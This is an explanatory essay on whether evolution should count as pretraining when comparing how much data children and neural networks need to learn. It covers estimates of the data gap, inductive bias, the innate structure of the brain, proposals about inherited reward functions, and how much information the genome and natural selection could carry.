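# Does evolution count as pretraining? Fairness in comparing how children and neural networks learn

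## What is being compared, and why do some call it unfair?

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are far more sample-efficient than artificial neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and most other current AI systems. A child talks fluently after hearing tens of millions of words, whereas developers train large language models (networks that learn to predict text) on trillions. This difference in the data needed for comparable skill is called the efficiency gap, and many people take it as a sign that current AI lacks something brains have. Some have long objected that the comparison is unfair, because a child inherits the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution and a network starts from random numbers.

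### How a network learns

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a language model, a developer feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a very large number of these steps, the weights hold all that the network has learned, including facts and grammar.

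A neural network's weights need starting values before training begins, and developers usually pick them at random. Training that starts this way is called training from scratch. Most people who adapt AI to a practical job instead take a network that someone else has already trained on a broad body of data and continue training it on their own data, such as medical records. The earlier stage is called pretraining, and it produces the weights from which later learning starts. A pretrained network needs far fewer medical records than an untrained one because it can already handle English. How much data the finished system needed therefore depends on whether the pretraining data is counted.

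A learner's starting point matters because data alone never determine what it should conclude. Suppose two learners see the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and have to guess the fifth. One expects each number to be a fixed multiple of the last and guesses 16. The other expects the numbers to follow a cubic polynomial and guesses 15, the next value on the only cubic that passes through all four points. Both rules fit the data perfectly. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour one solution over another that fits equally well. In a network, this bias can come from the layout of the connections, the training procedure or the starting weights.

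A prior is an inductive bias expressed as the probabilities a learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. Suppose the first learner starts with 90 percent on doubling and 10 percent on the cubic. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, the learner multiplies each figure by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Both hypotheses made the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 certain, so the learner remains at 90 to 10, and its preference comes entirely from the prior. That prior substitutes for data only if doubling is correct, in which case this learner is right after four numbers while the other needs at least a fifth. If the cubic is correct, the other learner has the advantage.

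### How large is the gap?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay published in June, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) gives a heavily rounded estimate. A person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood (eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day is about 105,000 hours). Developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Patel calls the difference "close to a million fold", which fits only the top of that range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, and a full million-fold difference would take 200 trillion.

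Patel also counts each word as one token. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a paper on how language models handle text, assumes 1.3 tokens per word. Using that figure would lower the two results to about 38,000 and 385,000, which makes little difference to the comparison.

The number of words a person hears and reads while growing up is less certain than a single figure suggests. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) estimated rough bounds. His upper bound, up to 400 million words by the age of 20, assumes a child who hears a million words a month and later reads two or three books a week. His lower bound, about 30 million words by the same age, assumes a child who hears about 100,000 words a month and gets none from reading. The lower bound deserves more attention than it usually gets because, as Frank points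 out, a child with so little input can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

A later paper, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026), gives a figure for toddlers. The table compares these estimates with a corpus of ten trillion tokens, counting one word as one token.

| Age | Words so far | Ten trillion tokens is larger by a factor of | Estimate from |
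|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | at most 30–40 million | 250,000 or more | Frank, 2026 |
| 5 | 6–60 million | 170,000 to 1.7 million | Frank, 2023 |
| 13 | 50–200 million | 50,000 to 200,000 | *Reading Without a Reader* |
| Adulthood | 200 million | 50,000 | Patel |
| 20 | 30–400 million | 25,000 to 330,000 | Frank, 2023 |

Other recent papers give similar figures. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) and *Baby Scale* (2026), two studies of small models trained on the language around individual children, both give 10 to 100 million words for early childhood and one to ten trillion for many large models, a difference of 10,000 to a million times. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both take their numbers from the same two earlier publications, one of them Frank's from 2023. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics,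 estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that comes to about 1.1 trillion words, well below the corpora Patel has in mind.

Sight and sound also add to a child's data. Patel estimates that they bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood.

All these ratios compare how much text each learner took in. The efficiency gap concerns how much a learner needs to reach comparable skill, and a model that has read trillions of words about law, chemistry and programming can do many things that no 20-year-old can. Part of its data gave it this broader range of abilities. The table shows why the ratios are a poor measure of the gap, since the multiple is larger for a three-year-old than for an adult, though the three-year-old knows less.

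Children and models can be compared more closely on narrower skills, where the size of the gap varies a great deal. *Reading Without a Reader* followed a small language model, Pythia-160m, through its training. The model's score on a standard test of grammaticality rose from chance, 48 percent, to 74 percent after about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 230 billion words. The figure for a child of 13 is about 100 million words, so even for grammar the gap was a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The paper offers this comparison only as an illustration, because children get speech aimed at them, in company, with things to look at and touch, while the model got adult prose.

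For learning words from sound, the gap nearly disappears. A group under Uri Hasson at Princeton used audio recordings from the first thousand days of eight children's lives to train one network per child, with no built-in knowledge of language. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026), a report for the Russian science magazine N + 1, describes the procedure. One part of the network cut the speech into 20-millisecond pieces, and a second part learned to predict the next pieces from the earlier ones. Each network received the recordings day by day, in the order the child had heard them, and reviewed each day's material at the end of that day to imitate what sleep does for memory. After about one simulated year, the networks could recognise the sounds of English, and they later learned several thousand words at almost the same pace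 as real children. Networks that got only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and those without the nightly review struggled even when they had plenty of data. So at least one part of language learning needs neither trillions of words nor an inherited knowledge of language. The large ratios, however, come from conversation and reasoning, which are much more advanced than learning words.

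### From the gap to a missing ingredient

The inference that many people draw has three steps:

1. People reach a given level of skill from far less data than neural networks need.
2. The difference lies in how the two learn.
3. Current AI therefore lacks an ingredient: a learning mechanism, an architecture, an objective or some built-in structure that brains have.

Step 1 is a measurement, and for language as a whole it looks reliable, even after generous allowance for the uncertainties above. In 2023, Frank expected a gap to persist under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the evaluations that researchers give to language models despite having encountered far less language than the models have.

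Step 2 is one of several possible explanations. Frank listed three others, which may all be true: evolution shaped human minds before they encountered any data; children tie words to what they see, hear and touch; and much of their language comes from conversations they take part in. He added that some of the apparent difference may come from the tests, which tend to be complex for models and simple for children. *Baby Scale* also names several probable causes, including the models' architecture, how they are trained and the kind of data they use. When two learners differ in starting point, materials and method, a difference in the amount of data alone does not show that the method is the cause.

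The objection from evolution is about the starting point. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) notes that researchers often train networks from a random state, whereas every brain has innate structure produced by generations of evolutionary optimisation. People who raise the objection liken that history to pretraining. On their account, the newborn's brain corresponds to the pretrained network, and childhood to the later training on the medical records. Counting a child's words but not evolution would then be like counting the medical records but not the trillions of tokens that came before.

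Someone who argues this way can fully accept step 1 but disputes step 2. If the child's advantage comes from a better start, the gap is not evidence that the child has a better way of learning, and step 3 loses its support.

Counting evolution as pretraining answers the claim that networks are missing something only if natural selection supplied what ordinary pretraining also supplies, a stock of general knowledge about the world. A pretrained network would then have had its equivalent. But natural selection may instead have supplied a structure or a learning rule that no amount of text puts into a network. In that case, the child's head start is the missing ingredient, and the objection only changes the account of where it came from. The objection is compatible with either possibility. Patel rejects it because the genome is too small to hold a trained network's weights and because even pretrained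 models need far more examples than an educated person to learn a new skill. He concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

### What a newborn inherits and what a teenager has learned

People who call the comparison unfair often conflate two kinds of preparation, evolution and earlier learning within a single life. In Patel's example, a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed enormous amounts of driving data for their cars. The teenager has also spent sixteen years watching objects move, judging distances, riding in cars and guessing what other people are about to do. That experience is learning from data within one life, not evolution, so a fair count can include it. Sixteen years hold at most about 93,000 waking hours, so adding them raises the teenager's total more than four thousandfold. Patel makes this allowance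 and still finds the car companies' data larger by at least three to four orders of magnitude.

What the teenager inherited was there before the first hour of experience, so no count of hours or words includes it. Only this inheritance can support the claim that evolution served as pretraining.

There is good evidence that a child's efficiency is not fixed at birth. Frank, in his 2026 paper, used parents' reports on which words 1,841 children could say, from five sets of repeated surveys covering ages 8 to 36 months in English, Norwegian and Japanese. He pictured each word as a bucket that fills by a drop every time the child hears it, and asked whether the drops stay the same size. In his model the odds that a child says a given word grow with age *t* in proportion to

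$$t^{\kappa}$$

where κ (kappa) measures acceleration. At κ = 1 every drop counts the same, and doubling the child's age doubles the odds. Frank's estimates ran from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at the lowest, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500, far more than the extra listening time could account for with drops of constant size. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from a handful of mentions at the zoo. Frank also trained versions of GPT-2, an older language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and there κ stayed around 1.

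It is unclear how to reconcile this with the Princeton networks, whose vocabularies grew in almost the same way as children's. Frank's models learned from transcripts rather than sound, and the two studies may have used different definitions of a learned word.

The acceleration is also hard to divide into inherited and learned parts. One cause that Frank considers is "learning to learn", in which children use the words and grammar they already have to work out new ones, so the preparation happens within their lifetime. Another is that memory and the speed of mental processing improve over the first three years, and some of this improvement presumably follows an inherited timetable. What evolution provides need not be complete at birth. Frank's evidence, which rests on how well statistical models fit the surveys, cannot be used to determine how much each cause contributes.

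The two famous comparisons therefore leave out different things. The twenty hours of driving practice exclude both evolutionary inheritance and sixteen years of life. The 200 million words are counted from birth, so they already include any earlier language a person learned from. They exclude sensory experience, which researchers can at least try to estimate, and whatever the child had before hearing a word.

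## In machine-learning terms, what did evolution supply?

Evolution could have given children several things that help them learn, and most of these correspond to something developers choose or produce when they build a neural network. The main candidates are initial weights, an architecture, a learning rule, settings such as the learning rate, a developmental schedule, and reward or loss functions. Pretraining produces only the weights, and developers have usually chosen the rest beforehand. How closely evolution resembles pretraining therefore depends on which of these a newborn inherits.

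In developmental psychology, *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman, Bates and colleagues, 1996) distinguished three ways in which genes can constrain what a brain comes to do, and these help to put the candidates in order. Genes could specify the brain's representations, which the book equates with the fine pattern of connections between neurons. They could specify its architecture, the coarser layout within which those connections form, or they could control the timing of its development. *Innateness and Emergentism* (Bates, Elman and colleagues, 1998) ranked the three by how much information the genes would have to contribute, with representations needing the most and timing the least.

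### The candidates

Initial weights are a network's version of representations. A developer can set them by hand or take them from pretraining, and an animal that inherited the equivalent would have working skills at birth. The roundworm *C. elegans* comes close, because the wiring of its 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses (the junctions between neurons) is largely the same in every member of an inbred strain. Some mammals inherit elaborate skills too. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador uses both examples in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019).

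The claim that weights are inherited is harder to defend for the human cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Bates and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers redirected signals from an animal's eye to the part of the cortex that normally handles sound, and that part developed a map of the visual field. When researchers moved pieces of cortex from one area to another, the pieces developed representations suited to the input in their new location. These results show that input strongly shapes cortical wiring, but not whether the cortex starts out blank. It could begin with an inherited pattern that unusual input overrides.

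*Rethinking Innateness* draws a stronger conclusion, that probably no higher-level knowledge is innate. This depends partly on the book's use of "knowledge" to mean only specific patterns of synaptic connections. The book accepts that genes may strongly favour the emergence of certain knowledge without containing it, and acknowledges that others may prefer a different definition.

Architecture covers several levels of layout. Elman (1999), in *Origins of language*, lists the types of neuron, the number of layers in a region, and the routes that connect regions to one another and to the senses. The counterparts in a neural network are the kind of unit, the number of layers, and separate channels for different inputs. The rat's sense of place shows how an animal can inherit a structure without its contents. Certain cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fire when the animal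 is in a particular spot. Young rats form a map from these cells the first time they explore open ground outside the nest, but which cell fires in which spot depends on the surroundings.

A learning rule determines how experience changes the connections. Neural networks mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce error. One rule found in brains is long-term potentiation, in which certain patterns of activity strengthen a synapse for a long time. Elman counts learning rules as part of the architecture because they are properties of the individual units.

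Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of the network and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In a growing brain, the number of cell divisions helps determine how many neurons form. Something like a learning rate may also change with age. *Rethinking supervised learning* (Hernandez-Garcia, 2020) cites work on sensitive periods in infancy, when the brain is especially open to learning to see or to acquire language.

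A developmental schedule is the order in which things happen. Developers can give a network easy material before hard material, and in animals the senses mature in sequence, which limits what a young brain has to process. Elman uses bird teeth to illustrate how much timing can matter. The last birds with teeth lived in the Cretaceous, yet tissue from a chick embryo can still help to form teeth when experimenters combine it with tissue from a mouse. Elman takes this to mean that birds kept the genetic information for teeth but lost the teeth themselves because the timing of an interaction between tissues changed. A small genetic change to a schedule can evidently have large effects on a body, though this doesn't establish how much schedules contribute to human learning.

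The 1996 division has no separate category for reward and loss functions. A loss function measures how wrong a prediction was, and a reward function scores the results of an action. Pain, hunger and the taste of salt play a similar role in animals. They define success but don't provide the skill needed to achieve it.

### The case for treating evolution as training

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". He thought abstract reasoning was a recent, thin addition that seems difficult only because people have not had long to master it.

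Zador, who quotes Moravec, applies this thought to learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders hatch ready to hunt, so even clever learning cannot account for most of what they do. Zador explains why selection would favour such innate abilities. If one species performs at 98 percent of its adult level from birth, while a competitor starts at 50 percent and takes a month to become equally good, the first species wins because more of its young survive that month and it reproduces sooner. Learning is useful when the world changes too quickly for genes to keep up. An animal that eats fruit may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

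Zador then describes evolution as a process that, like learning, extracts statistical regularities from the world, but far more slowly. He compares it to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, with the number of offspring as the reward. Animals are thus the product of two nested loops. In the outer loop, selection over generations shapes the learner, and in the inner loop, the learner adapts during its own life. A network trained from scratch has to get from a single process what animals get from both. Zador therefore suggests that supervised learning, which is training on examples labelled with the right answers, could just as well be called "supervised evolution", though he adds that this name would be equally inaccurate.

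Hernandez-Garcia goes further and describes evolution as having provided a pretrained model, with natural selection as the source of supervision. He cites Zador for this, but his description omits Zador's distinction between genetic inheritance and the reuse of a pretrained network. Developers who reuse a pretrained network usually transfer all or most of its connections. Animals pass on much less, because the genome can hold only a limited amount of information, and Zador expects that information to consist of general rules for wiring and learning.

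Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* gives the most thorough version of the analogy, matching gradient descent to evolution and in-context learning to a human lifetime. In in-context learning, a language model carries out a new task using instructions or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The pairing explains why evolution and gradient descent both take enormous amounts of data and can lose old abilities while acquiring new ones, whereas people and prompted models can pick up a skill from a handful of examples. Buckman also points out that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait over generations follows the gradient of fitness, much as weights follow the gradient of the error.

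Buckman raises two objections to his own view. Large language models have more parameters than human DNA could store, and a model at the start of a session is obviously far more capable than a baby. The second objection seriously weakens the comparison between pretraining and evolution. The model can already write fluent English and answer some chemistry questions, and no child gets those abilities from evolution. Pretraining must therefore also cover much of what people learn in childhood and at school.

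In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021; AGI is artificial general intelligence), Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety, instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training a network, and evolution to the engineers. Learning within a lifetime then corresponds to training, and an adult to the trained model. Byrnes also doubts that a model with fixed weights, such as the 2020 language model GPT-3, learns as people do. He argues that people keep changing what they know as they think, and that someone who could not would resemble an amnesiac.

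The three accounts lead to very different ways of counting data, as the last column of this table spells out.

| Account | Evolution corresponds to | A lifetime's learning corresponds to | A child's words are comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zador | Part of a network's training | The rest of its training | An unknown share of the training data |
| Buckman | Training by gradient descent | Learning within a session | The text in a prompt |
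| Byrnes | Engineers writing the code | Training | All the training data |

The efficiency gap is as large as it first appears if Byrnes is right, whereas Buckman's account removes the trillions of tokens from the comparison. Zador's account fits the capabilities of a pretrained model better than Buckman's does, but it provides no way to divide the tokens between evolution and childhood.

### Is choosing an architecture a kind of pretraining?

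In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under the post *Data and tokens a 30 year old human trains on*, a commenter argued that evolution resembles pretraining because it fixes some connections and the folds of the cortex, which greatly narrows the range of brains a person can end up with. Byrnes replied by comparing two twelve-layer networks. One is convolutional, a design common in image recognition, and the other is fully connected, so every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before. Given the same data, they will end up as very different models. Yet nobody calls the choice of a convolutional network pretraining, and a developer can pretrain either kind.

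Such a choice can greatly reduce the number of weights a network has to learn. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values, and connecting each of them to each of 1,024 units in the next layer takes 1,048,576 weights. A convolutional layer with the same number of units can use just nine, by sliding a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels across the image. The filter detects the same pattern wherever it appears, while the fully connected layer has to learn to detect it separately at each position, which takes more examples. The design therefore replaces some data, as the commenter supposed. But all nine weights can still start as random numbers, which contain no information about cats or faces before training.

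Byrnes is right that pretraining, in ordinary usage, produces weights, and the commenter agreed that "pretraining" was the wrong term for what he had in mind. He still held that evolution had greatly reduced what a person has to work out in a lifetime. The comparison of the two networks isn't evidence against that claim, and it can't establish what brains inherit. If people turn out to be born with detailed and useful connections in the cortex, "pretraining" would be a fair description after all. Whether they are is a question for biology, and it depends partly on whether a genome has room for such connections.

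It is more useful to ask what evolution supplied than whether it counts as pretraining, because pretraining on text can make up only for inherited knowledge. If children inherit an architecture, a learning rule or a set of rewards, a network's designers have to provide the equivalent, and they may not have found anything as good.

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, but it inherits an architecture, a learning rule and a loss function that people refined over decades. Zador notes that the structure of the visual system helped inspire convolutional networks, and he regards their restricted wiring as the kind of constraint we would expect evolution to produce in animals.

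Patel has also argued that evolution supplied design rather than knowledge. Zvi reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that Patel told Karpathy, an AI researcher, that evolution is closer to finding a learning algorithm than to pretraining. Karpathy agreed that the genome includes learning algorithms. Neither said in that exchange which features of the algorithm make people learn so efficiently.

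### Marblestone's proposal: an inheritance of rewards

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, told Patel in late 2025 that machine learning has neglected loss functions (*Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). The field favours simple ones, such as the error in predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution produced a large collection of loss functions that serve different brain areas and switch on at different stages of development, together forming a curriculum.

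He draws on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with an architecture and a learning rule but little knowledge. The Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inherited reactions and produces rewards. It has simple senses of its own. For instance, the superior colliculus, a visual area beneath the cortex, can detect faces and threats without learning to.

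An obvious difficulty is that genes cannot refer to most of what people come to care about. Marblestone explains the proposed solution with a spider:

1. Something small and dark moves quickly towards a person. The Steering Subsystem triggers a flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
2. Neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learn to predict the flinch from whatever was going on just before it.
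3. Their input includes concepts that the cortex has learned, among them the concept of a spider.
4. Later, the sentence "There's a spider on your back" activates that concept, and the person is frightened without seeing anything.

The genome needs to encode only the crude detector, the flinch and the machinery for predicting the flinch. Learning extends the fear to words, books and rooms. *Rethinking Innateness* describes an earlier model with a similar structure, which explains how chicks come to follow a particular object soon after hatching. In that model, an inherited bias below the cortex and a learning system have to work together to produce the behavior.

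Rewards could make learning more efficient by directing a child towards useful data. In Marblestone's account, inherited reactions to faces and eye contact help a baby become able to communicate. Patel observed in the interview that once people can learn from one another, a young hunter can listen to an elder explain how to make a spear instead of discovering it by trial and error. A few built-in social rewards could therefore give a child access to knowledge that would take many lifetimes to collect.

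Marblestone's main evidence comes from cell atlases. Fei Chen, Evan Macosko and other researchers have measured which genes are active in individual cells across the mouse brain and used the results to sort the cells into types. The regions that Marblestone assigns to the Steering Subsystem contain many more unusual types than the cortex does. He reasons that a circuit for a specific reflex needs particular neurons to connect without learning, which is easiest if they carry distinctive molecules and are therefore distinct types. A learning system can repeat the same few types over a large area. He also mentions fruit flies, in which particular dopamine signals train particular groups of neurons to predict food or harm.

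Patel also argued that a reward function may take only a line of computer code, so a thousand of them would fit easily into a genome that is too small to hold a large network's weights.

The cell atlases suggest that genes specify more detail below the cortex than in it, but they are weaker evidence that this detail consists of reward functions. The regions below the cortex also regulate the body, and many of their unusual cells may control breathing, temperature or movement. Marblestone says that researchers do not know how all these cells are connected or what their circuits do. The argument from economy shows that reward functions could fit in the genome, but so could a learning rule. Neither argument measures how much less data a learner would need with a richer set of rewards. Marblestone calls the proposal a hunch and takes seriously the possibility that the cortex also learns or draws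 inferences differently from current networks.

If he is right about where the detailed wiring is, the conclusions of *Rethinking Innateness* need little revision, because its case against inherited representations concerns the cortex and the specific circuits he describes lie mostly beneath it. Zador has also come to stress inherited wants. In *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), an essay for The Transmitter, he argues that a small set of them has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. The essay is about AI safety, however, so it adds little to the claim that rewards explain fast learning.

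### Where the analogy breaks down

Every step of gradient descent changes the weights that produced the error, but natural selection can change synapses only indirectly. A mutation changes a gene that affects how the brain grows, and this may alter millions of connections at once. In a large brain, selection can therefore favour a general wiring rule much more easily than it can correct one faulty connection. Zador thinks this may explain why the wiring of the visual cortex so closely resembles that of the auditory cortex, although they handle very different signals.

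Evolution and pretraining also have different objectives. A language model's loss measures its prediction error at every token. Genes spread when their carriers leave more descendants, and selection favors accurate knowledge only as far as it helps them do so. A tendency to flinch at harmless spiders can spread if a few spiders are dangerous and flinching has few disadvantages. So even a very long period of selection need not produce the broad, accurate picture of the world that a model gets from predicting text. Much of what people now learn, such as algebra and traffic law, did not affect reproduction for nearly all of that time.

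The greatest difference may be that each pretraining step starts from the weights the previous step produced, whereas animals lose almost everything they have learned when they die. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, compares the speed of learning and evolution in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which argues against using human evolution to predict sudden jumps in AI capabilities. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts twenty years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every evolutionary step. Culture preserves some of what people learn, and Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This estimate is rough because it treats a brain update and a generation of selection as equally informative, but the gap in speed would remain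 large under much less favourable assumptions.

Pretraining on text gives a network the kind of knowledge that genes do not transmit. A model that reads a chemistry textbook receives what chemists learned during their lives. A child can receive it too, but only through teaching and reading, which a count of childhood data already includes. In an October 2025 interview that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Karpathy similarly said that developers train AI by having it imitate people and the data they have put on the internet, and that this is a different process from evolution.

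For the same reason, it is misleading to add up everything a child's ancestors saw and heard and treat the total as the child's training data. An ancestor who spent years learning to track deer did not pass the skill on through her genes. If people who learned to track quickly had more children, selection could spread the traits that helped them learn, such as sharper eyesight, a better memory or more interest in watching animals. Their grandchildren would still have had to learn to track deer themselves.

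## How much information could evolution have written into the genome?

Nearly all the information that selection has accumulated reaches a newborn through DNA, so the size of the genome limits how much a child can inherit. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Time is another limit, because selection can add only so much information to a genome in each generation.

### Counting the letters

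The human genome is about 3 billion bases long. Each base is one of four chemical letters, so it takes two bits to record. The genome can therefore hold at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes (GB). Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives 3 GB, which is the size of a text file that uses one byte (eight bits) per letter. The lower figure strengthens his argument that a trained network's weights would not fit in the genome. Each person has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds little information.

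Zador compares this capacity with what a full description of the brain's wiring would need:

1. A human brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> connections.
2. Specifying where one connection ends means picking one neuron out of 10<sup>11</sup>. This takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits.
3. All the connections together need 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits.

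That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out the strength of each connection, which would take a few more bits. The estimate assumes that any neuron can connect to any other, whereas most real connections are short. If each neuron could connect only to its 10,000 nearest neighbours, specifying each connection would take about 13 bits, and the total would still be more than 200,000 times what the genome can hold.

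Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, make a similar calculation for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has a much smaller brain. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, more than 2,000 times the roughly 90,000 needed for a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect to which. The human genome is too small to hold such a table for the human brain, so it must instead provide rules by which a growing brain wires itself.

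### How much of the genome has selection shaped?

Most human DNA shows no sign of affecting survival or reproduction, so 0.75 GB probably overstates what evolution has recorded. In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated the useful share by looking for DNA that mutations have left intact. They lined up the genomes of pairs of mammals, such as human and horse, and measured the stretches between one inserted or deleted piece of DNA and the next. Where mutations do no harm, the lengths of these stretches follow a predictable pattern. The genomes had far more long stretches than this pattern predicts, presumably because animals with a mutation there tended to leave fewer offspring.

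Rands and colleagues calculated from this excess that selection now protects 8.2 percent of the human genome, with a range of 7.1 to 9.2 percent. That is about 250 million bases. At two bits each, they hold about 490 million bits, or 61 megabytes (MB).

Patel also points out that only 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins. This understates the useful part, since most of the protected DNA lies outside the protein-coding regions and includes switches that control when and where genes are active. At the other extreme, the ENCODE project found some biochemical activity in about 80 percent of the genome, which would come to 600 MB. But this activity is weak evidence that the DNA is useful, because a cell can copy or bind a piece of DNA without any benefit to the animal.

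Multiplying protected bases by two bits can also mislead. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, do this sum with a share of 7 percent and get 49 MB, enough for the text of about 80 English books. They then explain why they distrust it, using a model of evolution in which the effect of every base depends on all the others:

- A population starts with a random genome of 5 million bases and acquires helpful mutations until no single change can improve it.
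- This takes only about 17 mutations, so about one base in 300,000 has changed.
- Any further change would do harm, which means that selection now protects every base. The count therefore gives 10 million bits, although nearly the whole sequence is still random.

Real genes don't all depend on one another this much, but they often interact, so 61 MB may be much too high.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) gives reasons both to lower and to raise the figure, though the ceiling of 0.75 GB still applies. Protected DNA probably holds less than two bits per base, because several different sequences can often do the same job. However, DNA with no detectable sign of selection could hold a considerable amount in total. In one of the paper's simulations, selection slightly favoured one of two variants at each of 1,000 sites. Each site held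 less than a tenth of a bit on average, but together they held 88 bits and moved the population's traits far from what chance would produce. Many human traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, so information spread thinly across many sites may be an important part of what people inherit.

### The brain's share, and what is new since chimpanzees

It is hard to say how much of the protected DNA concerns the brain, because genes that help build neurons often have other functions elsewhere in the body. Purely for illustration, Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, assigns the brain a tenth of all new genetic information. At that share, about 6 MB of the 61 MB would concern the brain.

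The part that separates people from chimpanzees is smaller again, and it matters most for language because chimpanzees do not learn to talk. Where researchers can align the two genomes, they differ at roughly 35 million single bases, and about half of these changes happened in the human lineage. If the changes fell evenly across the genome, about 1.4 million of them would lie in the protected 8.2 percent. Listing their positions and new letters compactly would take around ten bits per change, or just under 2 MB in total. The useful changes probably need less, because selection removes many changes to protected DNA and some of those that remain make no difference. Insertions and deletions would add something.

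For comparison, Patel estimates that the leading AI models have roughly 5 trillion weights. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits but can round it to 4 with fairly little loss. The table uses 4 bits, for a total of 2.5 terabytes (2.5 million MB). This choice favours the genome in the comparison.

| What the count includes | Bits | Size | The model's weights are larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
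| The whole human genome | 6 billion | 750 MB | 3,300 |
| DNA that selection protects | 490 million | 61 MB | 41,000 |
| A tenth of that, for the brain | 49 million | 6 MB | 410,000 |
| Single-base changes in protected DNA since the split from chimpanzees | 15 million | 2 MB | 1.3 million |

File sizes are an imperfect measure, because a model's weights may hold much less knowledge than they have room for. We can also compare against the text that the model learned from. Ten trillion words would fill about 100 million books of 100,000 words each. Peck and Waxman's 49 MB could hold 80 such books, or perhaps a few hundred with good compression.

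### How fast can selection add information?

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) measured genetic information by how unlikely a result would be without selection. A result with a one in two chance represents one bit, and a result with a one in 1,024 chance represents ten bits. As a better gene variant replaces an older one, carriers of the older one leave fewer descendants. Kimura showed that a species gains information in proportion to this loss of fitness. His figure for the loss, 0.199, divided by the natural logarithm of 2, gives about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that around 100 million bits, or 12.5 MB, had accumulated over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period.

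Worden derived a similar limit in 1995. He counts information in an animal's observable traits instead of its DNA. If each pair of parents has *N* offspring and two survive to breed, selection chooses one in every *N*/2. The most information it can add in a generation is then about

$$\log_2\left(\frac{N}{2}\right)$$

bits. Four offspring allow one bit and sixteen allow three. All traits have to share this total, so whatever goes into resisting disease is not available for the brain.

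Typical rates would be well below the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. Forty bits are too many to arise by chance all at once, so the organ evolves in ten steps of 4 bits. Each step takes about 130 generations to spread through half the population. The whole process therefore takes about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation.

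In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a model in which sex makes evolution much faster. A genome in his model is a string of *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In every generation the population doubles and the less fit half dies. The population gains up to about one bit per generation without sex, and on the order of √*G* bits with it.

An example with 10,000 positions shows where the square root comes from. A random genome has 5,000 good positions on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Killing the worse half of the population raises the average by about 40. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can improve by a similar amount. After two or three hundred generations, nearly every position is good. The population has gained close to 10,000 bits, because each position was equally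 likely to be good or bad at the start. Without shuffling, the descendants of a few lucky individuals soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. Sex helps so much because it brings bad variants together in the same individuals, whose deaths remove many of them at once.

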